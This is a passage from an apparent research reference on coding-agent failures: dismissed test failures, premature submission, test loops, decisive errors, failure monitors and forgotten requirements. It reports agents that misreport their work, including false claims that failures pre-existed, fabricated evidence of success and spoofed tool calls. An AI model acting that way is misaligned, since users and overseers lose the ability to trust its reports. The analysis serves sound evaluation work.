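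| Model | Stages ending with a passing test | Hidden fail-to-pass tests passed after a passing test | Hidden fail-to-pass tests passed after a failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 65.8% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 70.0% | 57.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 77.6% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
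| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 68.4% | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| All | 73.8% | 52.7% | 45.2% |

The last column is unreliable for Grok and Gemini because each ended fewer than 20 stages with a failing test. Across all models, 367 of the 2,630 stages (14%) ended with a failing test, and about 12% ended with neither a pass nor a failure.

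The agent's own tests predicted the hidden test results poorly, partly because a test can call the right function but expect the wrong output. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the agent had received a specification that explicitly stated the behavior the first failing test expected. The agents may have misread the specification, forgotten it or written code that didn't do what they intended.

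### Dismissed test failures

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test (87.5%), the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321 stages. Hunyuan 4 Preview, the only model with separate counts, made this claim about 44 of its 46 failures and had run that check for five of the 44.

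Many of these claims may have been right. About 166 of the 367 stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, and the agent dismissed the failure in all but 46 stages. So at least 120 of the dismissals came from stages in which the new behavior worked. Wang and colleagues also label the evidence for each claim as supported by a baseline test, unverified or contradicted by the log.

A baseline test runs the code without the agent's change. In an example from *ANTE* (2026), an agent found that 13 tests also failed without its change, all because of network errors, which is a good reason to dismiss those failures. But the comparison only works if the tests run. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an attempt on the task pytest-10051 in which the agent restored the original files, but a shell error stopped the command before any test started. The empty output gave no information about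 the baseline, and the agent later ran the comparison again.

Even a proper baseline test shows only that a failure existed before the current stage. In FeatureArc, later stages start from code that includes the agent's earlier work, so the agent may have caused the "pre-existing" failure itself.

An agent can also correctly find that a test fails without its change, but draw the wrong conclusion from this. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested agents on chains of 20 requests, each in a new conversation. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a method to the Python library lkml. Two tests of another method failed, and Fable 5 confirmed that they also failed without its change. The tests were outdated because they expected a colon that the method should leave out, according to an earlier request. Fable 5 added the colon to make them pass, which broke two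 hidden tests. Its new conversation didn't contain the earlier request, so it was assuming, without verifying, that the tests expected the correct behavior.

A contradicted dismissal is better evidence of lost state. Wang and colleagues give no count or example of these, but a version of the `skip_blank` bug can illustrate one:

1. At step 4, before changing anything, the agent runs the reader's tests. All 14 pass, including `test_drops_blank_rows`.
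2. At step 9, it changes line 42 to `return all(cell == "" for cell in row)`.
3. At step 10, it runs the tests again. `test_drops_blank_rows` fails, because empty cells are `None`.
4. At step 11, it writes that this failure was there before its change, and submits.

The log shows that the claim at step 11 is false and that the agent had already received the result that disproves it. If the agent believed the claim, this is lost state. But if it had written at step 10 that the test passed before the edit, it probably still knew this at step 11 and disregarded it. If the scaffold had removed the output of step 4 before step 11, the agent more likely forgot.

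A researcher also has to check that both runs included the same test under the same conditions. A test that depends on a network can pass at step 4 and fail at step 10 for reasons unrelated to the edit. The agent would then be wrong to say that the failure existed before its edit, even though the edit didn't cause it.

The models' labels for dismissal evidence matched the first author's in 41 of 44 cases. This is only weak evidence that the models label contradicted claims correctly, because so few dismissals had a baseline test. If contradictions were also rare, labeling every dismissal "unverified" would have produced about as many matches.

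Cuadron and Gupta also sampled 300 wrong submissions by five models from an earlier set of runs, in which one conversation continued through the whole chain. In at least 43 (14.3%), the agent's own output had named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. The count doesn't show whether the agents had overlooked the failure, forgotten it or explained it away.

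### Four reasons for premature submission

Judge labels such as "gave up prematurely", which the SWE-agent study and *SWE-EVO* (2025) both use, don't show why an agent stopped. FeatureArc's labels and what the agent wrote before stopping together help identify the reason.

| Reason | Evidence in the log | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| False belief that the work is done | The agent runs a check that passes, or misreads one that doesn't, and says the work is complete | Depends on the source of the belief; lost state if the agent had seen a result that disproves it |
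| Lowered standard for "done" | The agent says what it must check or achieve, acknowledges that it hasn't, and submits | Possibly a changed objective |
| Exhausted budget | The run ends at a limit, with no decision to submit | None of the five |
| No way to run the tests | Attempts to run them end in environment errors | None of the five, or an unverified assumption if a working method was available |

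Agents probably often mistake wrong work for correct work, because they usually test it before submitting it. Cuadron and Gupta compared their 300 wrong submissions with 300 correct ones. The agents had run tests before 99.7% of the wrong submissions and 98.7% of the correct ones. The last test run had passed in 78.0% of the wrong cases and 73.0% of the correct ones. Requiring agents to run some test before they submit would therefore prevent few of these errors.

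It is harder to show that an agent lowered its standard. In a task from *CLI-Universe* (2026), an agent had to translate a COBOL program into Python so that both produced identical files. It wrote a script to compare the files, but the script crashed because some variables were undefined. The agent noted the mistake but declared the task complete without running a corrected script. Its program wrote data to the wrong position in the file, which a working comparison could have revealed.

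This agent knew that its check had failed to run, so it accepted less evidence than it had set out to collect. It may still have believed the program was correct, in which case its objective hadn't changed. A thought such as "the files may differ, but this is good enough" would be much stronger evidence that the objective had changed.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) classifies as premature a run in which the agent submits and then reports that all tests passed. The agent could have misread a result, or it could have made up the claim if no tests ran. Its final message isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

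Budget limits are easier to identify because the scaffold records them. FeatureArc gives agents four hours per stage but has no stop reason for running out of time, so a stage that ran out would need another label. Labeling it "without verification" would wrongly suggest that the agent chose to stop.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added faults to 102 repair tasks and tested eight models to study agents whose environment prevents them from doing their work. Some of the faults prevented testing but not editing, for example by making the test files unreadable. In such a case, the agent should finish what it can and report that the fix is unverified, and stopping there isn't premature. *RepoLaunch* (2026) uses the label "execution failure" for a different problem, in which the agent doesn't know how to run the repository.

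Other faults disappeared if the agent tried again. In ten runs, the agent asked for human help and submitted an empty patch, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. These agents stopped too early because they assumed, without checking, that the fault was permanent.

Agents more often made the opposite mistake of continuing despite faults that only outside help could fix, such as a read-only source folder. They had enough evidence to recognize the problem after about 7.5 steps on average, yet 34.0% of these runs continued until they reached the limit. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help reduced this to 6.7%. A broken environment can therefore cause a run to exhaust its budget, and a researcher who reads only the last steps might miss the cause.

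### Missing final checks in successful runs

A run that ends without a test isn't necessarily more likely to have failed. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 63.2% of solved runs and 58.2% of failed ones had no test or similar check that came both after the last source edit and within the last five actions. This measure overstates how much work went untested, because an agent that tested its fix and then spent six steps reviewing it would count as having no final check.

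Shu and colleagues also counted runs in which the agent said the problem was fixed but had not run a successful check since its last source edit. This happened in 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of solved ones. The small difference may partly reflect task difficulty.

Agents can also keep checking after they have finished. In an experiment from *Done, But Still Working*, researchers waited until an agent's own tests first passed, then asked whether it wanted to submit. It said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests 61–72% of the time, so that choice was weak evidence that the work was unfinished.

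### Broken test loops

In a *broken test loop*, an agent keeps running a test that can't pass or doesn't run the changed code. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader behavior, rerunning the same tests without a new patch in between. The study covered 1,200 runs on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Claude Code with one model and mini-SWE-agent with three. Depending on the setup, 50% to 83% of runs contained such repeats.

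Most of these repeats didn't prevent success. MiniMax-M3 had the highest rate, with repeated tests on 249 of the 300 tasks, but it solved 218 of the 300. It must therefore have solved at least 167 of the tasks on which it repeated tests.

The measure also includes sensible repeats, such as rerunning a test without a new patch because the first output was cut off or because the agent has installed a missing package. But it would not include repeated runs of the same failing test if the agent edited irrelevant code between them, even if the test could never pass.

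The error messages and the actions between runs help separate the variants:

- The test can't start. In django-13158, Claude Code ran a test module eight times in the same way and got the same module error each time. The agent had probably assumed the wrong way to run the tests. It still solved the task.
- The test runs but can't pass because of something outside the agent's control, such as a missing network connection. A baseline test with the same error is the best evidence.
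- The test doesn't exercise the change. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a test that still passed after a formatting change because it removed the line breaks before comparing the text. Running it again gave the agent no information about the change. To identify this variant, a researcher has to read the test as well as its result.
- The test is informative, but the agent has stopped making progress. The log shows the same failure and the same diagnosis, with no useful change between runs.

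The judge in *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a similar distinction for loops in general. It treats repeated edits, tests or failures without progress as evidence that an agent is stuck, but counts the agent as still making progress if the failures change or the agent tries a new explanation. The judge receives commands and error messages but not file contents, so it would have trouble recognizing a test that doesn't exercise the change.

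Like other repeated steps, a test loop is evidence of lost state only if the agent's thoughts show that it forgot the earlier results. An agent that reruns a test to check whether an error was temporary still remembers those results.

Repeating tests less often may save money without solving more tasks. Hu and colleagues gave agents general instructions, including one to rerun tests only after a code change or with new evidence. With these instructions, Sonnet 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent repeated tests 39% less often and cost 42% less on 200 other Verified tasks, but its share of solved tasks barely changed, from 72.5% to 73.0%. The instructions also targeted other wasteful behavior, so fewer test runs account for only part of the savings.

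## When the decisive error occurs and what causes it

An agent that keeps rerunning a failing test may have gone wrong much earlier, for example when it settled on a diagnosis. A July 2026 study looked for that earlier moment in 1,184 failed runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents do by typing commands in a terminal, such as setting up a shared folder. The percentages may not carry over to SWE-bench. The study is still useful here because its labels describe what the agent knew or believed when it went wrong, which most SWE-bench studies don't record.

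The researchers collected 3,843 runs from seven models in three scaffolds (OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2). They kept 1,794, excluding runs that were incomplete or had timed out, so the sample probably underrepresents agents stuck in loops. Claude models drafted the labels, and two human annotators checked each failed run. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for its timing. This agreement is high, but the annotators may simply have accepted the draft labels, as TRAIL's reviewers may have done.

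Defects in the benchmark may also have caused some of the failures. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The failure study also covers 89 tasks, though they may not be the same ones.

### Three moments in a failed run

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run.

| Moment | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
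| Decisive error | The agent makes the mistake that leads to the failure | 7 |
| Point of no recovery | From here on, the agent has no realistic way back to a solution | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The environment returns evidence that something is wrong | about 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in the first quarter or so. Measured within each run, the median gap in which the agent could correct the error was one step, although the difference between the medians seems to suggest about five. In 39% of runs, the agent had no step in which to recover, and in 20% it had more than ten.

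Researchers can identify the decisive error and the point of no recovery only in hindsight. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Two runs could therefore be identical up to and including a wrong guess at step 7, and the guess would count as a decisive error only in the run that failed. Identifying the point of no recovery depends even more on later events, because the main evidence that an agent couldn't recover is that the run failed.

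Researchers usually define a decisive error by what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a step contains one if replacing it with a correct action, and taking correct steps afterward, would have turned the failure into a success. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because an agent could have succeeded on almost any solvable task by opening the right file at step 1 and doing everything right from then on. Annotators therefore still have to judge which steps were mistakes.

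In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested such judgments on failed runs from SWE-bench and two similar benchmarks. Annotators marked the earliest decisive error in 102 runs. For 30 of these, they wrote a corrected version of that step without consulting the reference patch, then let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. However, there was no comparison group. Some agents might have succeeded on a second try without a correction, and a correct diagnosis would probably have helped at other steps too.

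*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* locates the decisive error by measurement instead of judgment. Its researchers resumed 47 failed SWE-bench Verified runs from many steps, about 331 times per run, and counted how often the agent then succeeded. The largest drop in the success rate came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, close to the Terminal-Bench result. In 35 of the 47 runs, the drop came no later than the agent's first edit.

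But in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. Naming one decisive step in such a run is a simplification. A human annotator also marked the first mistake in some of these runs. The researchers tested ten of the marked steps, and the chance of success didn't fall at five of them.

The method also can't find a decisive step if the agent had almost no chance of solving the task from the start. The agent failed 28 of the study's 150 tasks in all eight attempts. An annotator could still mark a first mistake in those runs, although avoiding it might not have changed the outcome.

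### How far the timing applies to SWE-bench

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares SWE-bench with Terminal-Bench. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging it by what the agent knew at the time. Agents still solved the task in 72% of the SWE-bench runs with a mistake, but in only 19% of such runs on Terminal-Bench.

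Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. On SWE-bench, the agents failed to catch the mistake by reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or error trace often exposed it. Many terminal jobs provide no such check. The models and tasks also differed between the two sets, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, the point of no recovery probably comes later on SWE-bench, and fewer runs reach it.

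Wang, Xie and Huo attributed 41% of the decisive errors they found to the search for the right code, 42% to writing the patch, 11% to checking it and 6% to using tools or commands. They kept only runs that failed exactly one test, so their sample may contain more near misses than usual. A wrong belief about the shell or the machine caused the failure in both published Terminal-Bench examples below. Errors of that kind would mostly belong in the tools and commands group.

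### The causes of decisive errors

The Terminal-Bench annotators assigned one cause to each decisive error. The last column compares these causes with the five kinds of failure used throughout this reference.

| Cause | Definition | Share | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% | Unverified assumption or misread task |
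| Specification neglect | The agent ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% | Lost state, changed objective or misread task |
| Output misreading | The agent misinterprets a command's output or an error message | 4.4% | None exactly |
| Ignored signal | The agent continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% | Lost state, or none |
| Premature action | The agent acts before making a basic check | 3.7% | Unverified assumption |
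| Knowledge gap | The agent lacks the necessary knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% | Wrong fix or unverified assumption |
| Capability limitation | The agent chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out incorrectly | 8.8% | Wrong fix |
| Environment blocker | Something outside the agent's control prevents success | 8.8% | None |
| Other | Anything else | 0.6% | None |

The researchers call the first five causes *epistemic*, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information that was available. Together they account for 57.9% of failures. "Available" here includes facts that the agent could have looked up but never did, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents lost track of information they already had.

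False premises make up more than half of the epistemic group and cover two of the five kinds. In the `skip_blank` example, the errors of the agent that guessed how the library stores empty cells and the agent that misread the issue would both count as false premises, although the first agent needed to print a row of the table and the second needed to reread the issue.

Specification neglect combines forgetting with ignoring. Suppose a task says that an output file must be sorted, and the agent leaves it unsorted:

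- If the agent listed the requirement at step 1 and at step 30 wrote that the order didn't matter to the user, it probably forgot.
- If it wrote that sorting would take too long and skipped it, it knowingly lowered its goal, which is closer to a changed objective.
- If it never mentioned sorting, it may have overlooked the requirement from the start, and the log can't settle the question.

If the annotators applied the definitions strictly, lost state would fall mostly under specification neglect and ignored signals, which together make up 19.0% of failures. That is a rough upper limit for lost state, since both labels also include agents that remembered the relevant information. But the figure counts only decisive errors, so, as in Jiang and colleagues' study, it misses any loss of state after the decisive error.

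The epistemic share also depends on the model and the scaffold. It was lowest for Qwen in OpenHands (44%) and highest for Claude in Terminus 2 (80%). Claude's share in OpenHands was 57%, so the scaffold alone made a 23-point difference.

### A directory change that did nothing

The researchers print a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website in a Git repository and commit it (task git-workflow-hack9).

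1. At step 2, GPT-5 was in the folder `/app`. It ran a command that searched for the repository and was supposed to move into it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 assumed that it was now inside the repository. The annotators marked this as the decisive error.
2. At step 6, it ran two Git commands to set up a branch and began to build the site. The annotators placed the point of no recovery here.
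3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site in `/app` without an error.
4. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git replied that this was not a Git repository.

The printed command suggests why step 2 produced no error. It passed the search result to `dirname`, which returns the folder part of a path. If the search found nothing, `dirname` would have returned a single dot, which stands for the current folder. The shell would then have changed to the folder it was already in, which doesn't cause an error.

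This is an unverified assumption rather than a case of forgetting, because GPT-5 had never seen evidence that it was inside the repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have corrected it. The run resembles one in Jiang and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5 used a text-replacement command that matched nothing and also reported no error. In both cases, GPT-5 took the absence of an error as confirmation.

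The later labels are more debatable. The published log shows no output for the Git commands at step 6, but Git normally prints an error when run outside a repository. If the excerpt omits such an error, the first visible sign came at step 6 rather than step 23, and GPT-5 also ignored a clear signal.

It is also unclear why step 6 was the point of no recovery. The error at step 23 showed exactly what was wrong, and an agent that understood this error could have found the repository and copied the finished pages there. The label seems to mean that GPT-5 never revisited its assumption, not that the mistake could no longer be corrected.

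### A missing program read as a missing permission

In the other published case (task acl-permissions-inheritance), a Gemini model in mini-SWE-agent had to create the folder `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it.

1. At step 1, the agent wrote that it would create the folder as requested. It used `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights. The shell answered that it could not find `sudo`.
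2. At step 2, the agent wrote that it didn't seem to have sudo privileges. It ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which creates the folder and then a user group. The same error came back.
3. At step 3, it wrote that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared` and would use `/tmp/srv/shared` instead. It again added a `sudo` command, and again got the error.
4. From step 5 to step 10, it built the folder inside its own home directory and applied the access rules there.
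5. In its last check, it confirmed that the rules were in place, on a folder in the wrong location.

The message at step 1 meant only that the program was missing. The output at step 2 showed that the shell had looked for `sudo`, which came after `&&`. The shell runs that part only if the command before it succeeds, so `/srv/shared` must already have been created when the agent gave up on it. The final check showed that the new folder belonged to the administrator account and was in that account's home directory, so the agent probably had administrator rights all along.

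The annotators labeled this a false premise, but the agent also misinterpreted error messages, which the same table lists as a separate cause. Either label would have been reasonable, so the shares of 30.7% and 4.4% depend partly on how the annotators chose between the two.

In terms of the five kinds, an unverified assumption here led to a changed objective. The agent stated the task correctly at step 1 but later worked on a folder that it knew the user hadn't asked for. It switched only because it assumed the request was impossible. Reminding it of the task would have done little, but listing the contents of `/srv` would have shown the requested folder.

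### After the point of no recovery

Most agents kept working after the point where they could no longer recover. The researchers counted these remaining steps as wasted and sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did in them.

| Main behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
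| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected an error but misdiagnosed it. They wasted the most steps, probably because each new repair seemed reasonable given the diagnosis. On SWE-bench, some of the runs that Kim and colleagues label "confused thrashing" may follow the same pattern.

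Successful agents recovered from their errors in a median of five steps, while failed recoveries lasted 12. About three quarters of both successful and failed runs contained a visible error signal, but 92% of the successful agents responded to at least one, compared with 37% of the failed agents. The real difference is probably smaller, because the researchers counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. Failed agents typically had about 12 steps before that point, while successful agents never reached it and had the whole run to respond.

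### Fabricated success

Fabricated success was the main behavior in 15% of failed runs and appeared at some point in 26%. The label applies only when the agent fakes evidence, such as by inventing a result. Mistakenly claiming that the work is done is not enough.

Mistaken or incomplete reports are more common than fabricated ones. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own code over several steps, found that agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps. Such a report can be an honest mistake if the agent relied on its own tests. In another 26%, the agents named specific failures or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. This is closer to premature submission than to fabrication.

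The Terminal-Bench researchers conclude that failure leads agents to fabricate results, rather than the reverse. In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover, and the median start was exactly at that point. But annotators had to judge where that point was, and an agent that starts inventing results has often stopped trying. If they treated the fabrication itself as a sign that the run was lost, the two moments would coincide by definition. Some of those agents might have recovered if they had kept working.

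The 26% figure probably doesn't apply to SWE-bench. Rahman and colleagues found faked success most often in open-ended, scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose it. SWE-bench runs hidden tests on the patch, so a false report can't raise the score, though the agent may not take this into account.

An agent that knowingly fakes a result seems to have switched from trying to finish the task to trying to appear finished. To support this reading, the log should show that the agent first tried to do the task and later knew that its evidence was false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises another possibility but doesn't test it: training may reward the appearance of completion. On simple tasks, the easiest way to appear finished is to do the work, so the two goals lead to different behavior only when the task gets hard. An agent trained this way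 would keep the same objective throughout the run, even though its log would look as if the objective had changed.

Fabrication can also make the logs less reliable. The same paper cites an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. Studies of trajectories generally assume that the recorded results came from the environment, which was not always true in those transcripts.

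### Detecting a failure while the agent is working

If decisive errors come early, a monitor that recognized them could prevent a lot of wasted work. The Terminal-Bench researchers tested a monitor that read each run up to a certain step and judged whether the run had failed. It flagged 18.2% of failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements.

| Type of failure | Flagged with the task name only | Flagged with the requirements |
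|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |
| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |
| Environment errors | 38% | 42% |

A monitor can recognize environment errors from their messages without information about the task, but it can detect an ignored requirement only if it is told what the agent should have done. With this extra information, the monitor raised false alarms on only 2–3% of the early parts of successful runs, so it was not simply flagging runs more readily.

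The monitor mostly confirmed failures that had already happened, flagging only 3.7% to 8.7% of them before the point of no recovery. To give an early warning in the run with the failed directory change, it would have had to flag a command that printed no error and was followed by 16 steps of ordinary web pages.

Studies of SWE-bench agents often report much better predictions, but these can come from recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that never reads the logs and rates every run of django-10973 as risky gets an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a predictor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful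 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Within either task, the same predictor scores 0.5.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. They estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in 147,002 coding runs, that its monitors could not tell good attempts from bad ones on the same issue after 20,000 tokens, although 88% of the agents in its main dataset had already run a test by then.

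These results fit the finding that SWE-bench runs often lose most of their chance of success before the first edit. In *Executable Prefix Values*, 81% of decisive steps were read-only, compared with 75% of all steps. An agent that opens the wrong class and treats it as the source of the bug looks much like one that opens the right class. To tell them apart, a monitor would need the bug's location, and finding that is most of the problem the agent is trying to solve.

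Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, report a more useful monitor, which usually skips the opening steps and can raise an alarm at any later point. When they set it to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 15% to 20% of the tokens across four models. This is consistent with the other studies, because a monitor can save tokens by stopping runs on tasks that the agent nearly always fails, and because warning signs become clearer later in a run.

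At a looser setting, Wang, Lyu and colleagues restarted the stopped runs, each with a fresh budget. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new attempt received the old edits as an optional patch, but only to 66.8% when it started from scratch, so some of the work in the stopped runs was worth keeping. When Srinivasan and colleagues made restarts from scratch share a fixed budget with the original attempt, letting the agent continue was better in 216 of the 224 settings they tested.

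Restarting can work if the timing is right. In the study that resumed runs from many steps, the researchers chose 30 runs in which a new attempt seemed more promising than continuing, and restarted them at step 7 on average. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding those points took hundreds of trial continuations per run, which would use far more compute than restarting saves.

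## Forgotten requirements, changed goals and work beyond the request

In the Terminal-Bench study, about 15% of decisive errors involved a requirement the agent had ignored or forgotten. Agents have fewer chances to forget a requirement on SWE-bench, because a single issue contains the whole request. In ordinary work, users often add requirements along the way. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions and found that forgotten requirements were one of the two most common problems in failed runs.

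### Requirements that arrive one at a time

The benchmark has 75 tasks, 25 each from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas. Raghavendra and colleagues picked tasks with many requirements and gave the requirements to a simulated user instead of the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT 5.5 plays the user, a busy senior developer modeled on real coding sessions. The user opens with a vague request, then criticizes one thing at a time, and can read the agent's files but can't edit them or run tests. The original task's tests or grading criteria determine whether the agent's submission succeeds.

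In one task, the agent has to let several independent data streams share one connection in kcp-go, a networking library. The user first describes this in general terms and asks for a quick plan. After seeing the code, the user asks for different configuration options. Later, the user asks for exactly six traffic counters and rules out several others.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved when given the full request up front and when working with each of three versions of the simulated user. The neutral version has no persona and gives the requirements in fewer messages.

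| Model | Full request up front | Neutral user | Demanding user (Opus 4.7) | Demanding user (GPT 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

The two strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks when the requirements came from a user. Forgetting could explain part of this, since a longer conversation contains more to remember, but scores did not fall steadily as conversations got longer. With GPT 5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 had about 12 exchanges per task instead of seven and solved more tasks. GPT 5.5 also inspected the code four to five times as often, so it may have given the agents more complete requirements. Each column covers 75 tasks, so a gap of four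 percentage points is only three tasks.

### What the judge counted as forgotten

GPT 5.5 also served as the judge for 287 failed runs and could give each run several of five labels.

| Label | Definition | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Technical implementation bug | The agent had the requirement and understood it, but its code was wrong | About a third |
| Forgotten requirement | The agent ignored a requirement from an earlier message and never implemented it | About a third |
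| Misinterpretation or bad assumption | The agent misunderstood the requirement or guessed instead of asking | About 14% |
| Missing user requirement | The simulated user never mentioned the requirement | About 12% |
| Regression | While handling a new requirement, the agent broke something that had worked | The rest |

These are shares of labels, so they don't mean that a third of failed runs contained a forgotten requirement. Raghavendra and colleagues don't report a comparison with human labels or explain how they chose the 287 runs from about 600 failures. The judge was the same model as one of the agents and one of the simulated users, so it may have judged some conversations in which it was both the agent and the simulated user.

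Some of the missing user requirements that Raghavendra and colleagues attribute to the simulator may be the agent's fault. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted prematurely, after the user's first correction and before the user could mention the remaining requirements.

The example of a "forgotten requirement" comes from Kombu, a Python messaging library. The agent had to make sure that only one program, the active consumer, reads from a queue at a time. The user first required the library to call a function, `on_cancel`, when it cancels a consumer. Later, the user asked for a method that promotes a chosen consumer by hand, and then added that a demoted consumer must receive the same call. The agent wrote the method, but it did not call `on_cancel` for the demoted consumer.

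The agent may have remembered the requirement but made an incomplete repair, adding the call for automatic demotions without seeing that manual promotion needed it too. The example includes none of the agent's reasoning, which would help show whether it forgot.

An agent that forgets a requirement is still building what the user wants, but with a piece missing. This is closer to lost state than to a changed objective, although the agent has lost part of the request rather than the contents of a file. But a requirement labeled as forgotten may also be one that the agent overlooked from the start or set aside on purpose, as with "specification neglect" in the Terminal-Bench study.

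The better models usually leave out only a small part of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every version of the code against a list of 6 to 18 smaller goals for each task. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of these goals on average, but missing one goal out of ten can be enough to fail a task. The simulated user is instructed to check the code before approving it, so if a run with an omission ended in approval, the user had missed the omission too.

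### Leaving a plan without leaving the goal

Agents showed almost no evidence of losing their goal in one set of much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents build browser games from an empty folder, following a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. A typical run takes several hours and about a thousand model calls, and the scaffold condenses the agent's context several times.

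Bai and colleagues measured two things that the goal-deviation labels in TRAIL and MAST don't separate. *Goal retention* is the share of the agent's operations that serve the task, including any changes approved during the run. *Plan adherence* is the share that follow the first plan the agent wrote before coding. They calculated both in the same way:

1. They listed the main agent's operations, such as file edits and commands, and divided each run into four quarters with equal numbers of operations.
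2. They drew up to eight operations at random from each quarter, about 8% of the total.
3. A model reviewer labeled each operation as aligned, deviating or unclear, once for the goal and once for the plan.
4. They left out the unclear operations and calculated the share of the rest that were aligned, giving more weight to operations from longer quarters.

The table shows the results for the largest third of tasks.

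| Model and measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both measures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3, goal retention | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3, plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

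GPT-6.1 Sol followed its first plan less closely near the end, but the work outside the plan still contributed to the game, and most of it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. In the `skip_blank` example, an agent might plan to change how `cells.py` converts zeros, then discover that other functions need those numbers and fix `is_blank` instead. It has left its plan but is still fixing the same bug. An agent that misread the issue when it wrote its plan can also follow that plan perfectly while working towards the wrong goal.

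Kimi K3's goal retention was lowest in the first quarter of a run, but forgetting should get worse as a run goes on. Bai and colleagues also count violations of rules about how to work against goal retention, such as writing code when the instructions asked only for a plan. Without these violations, Kimi K3's goal retention across all tasks rises from 96.1% to 99.3%.

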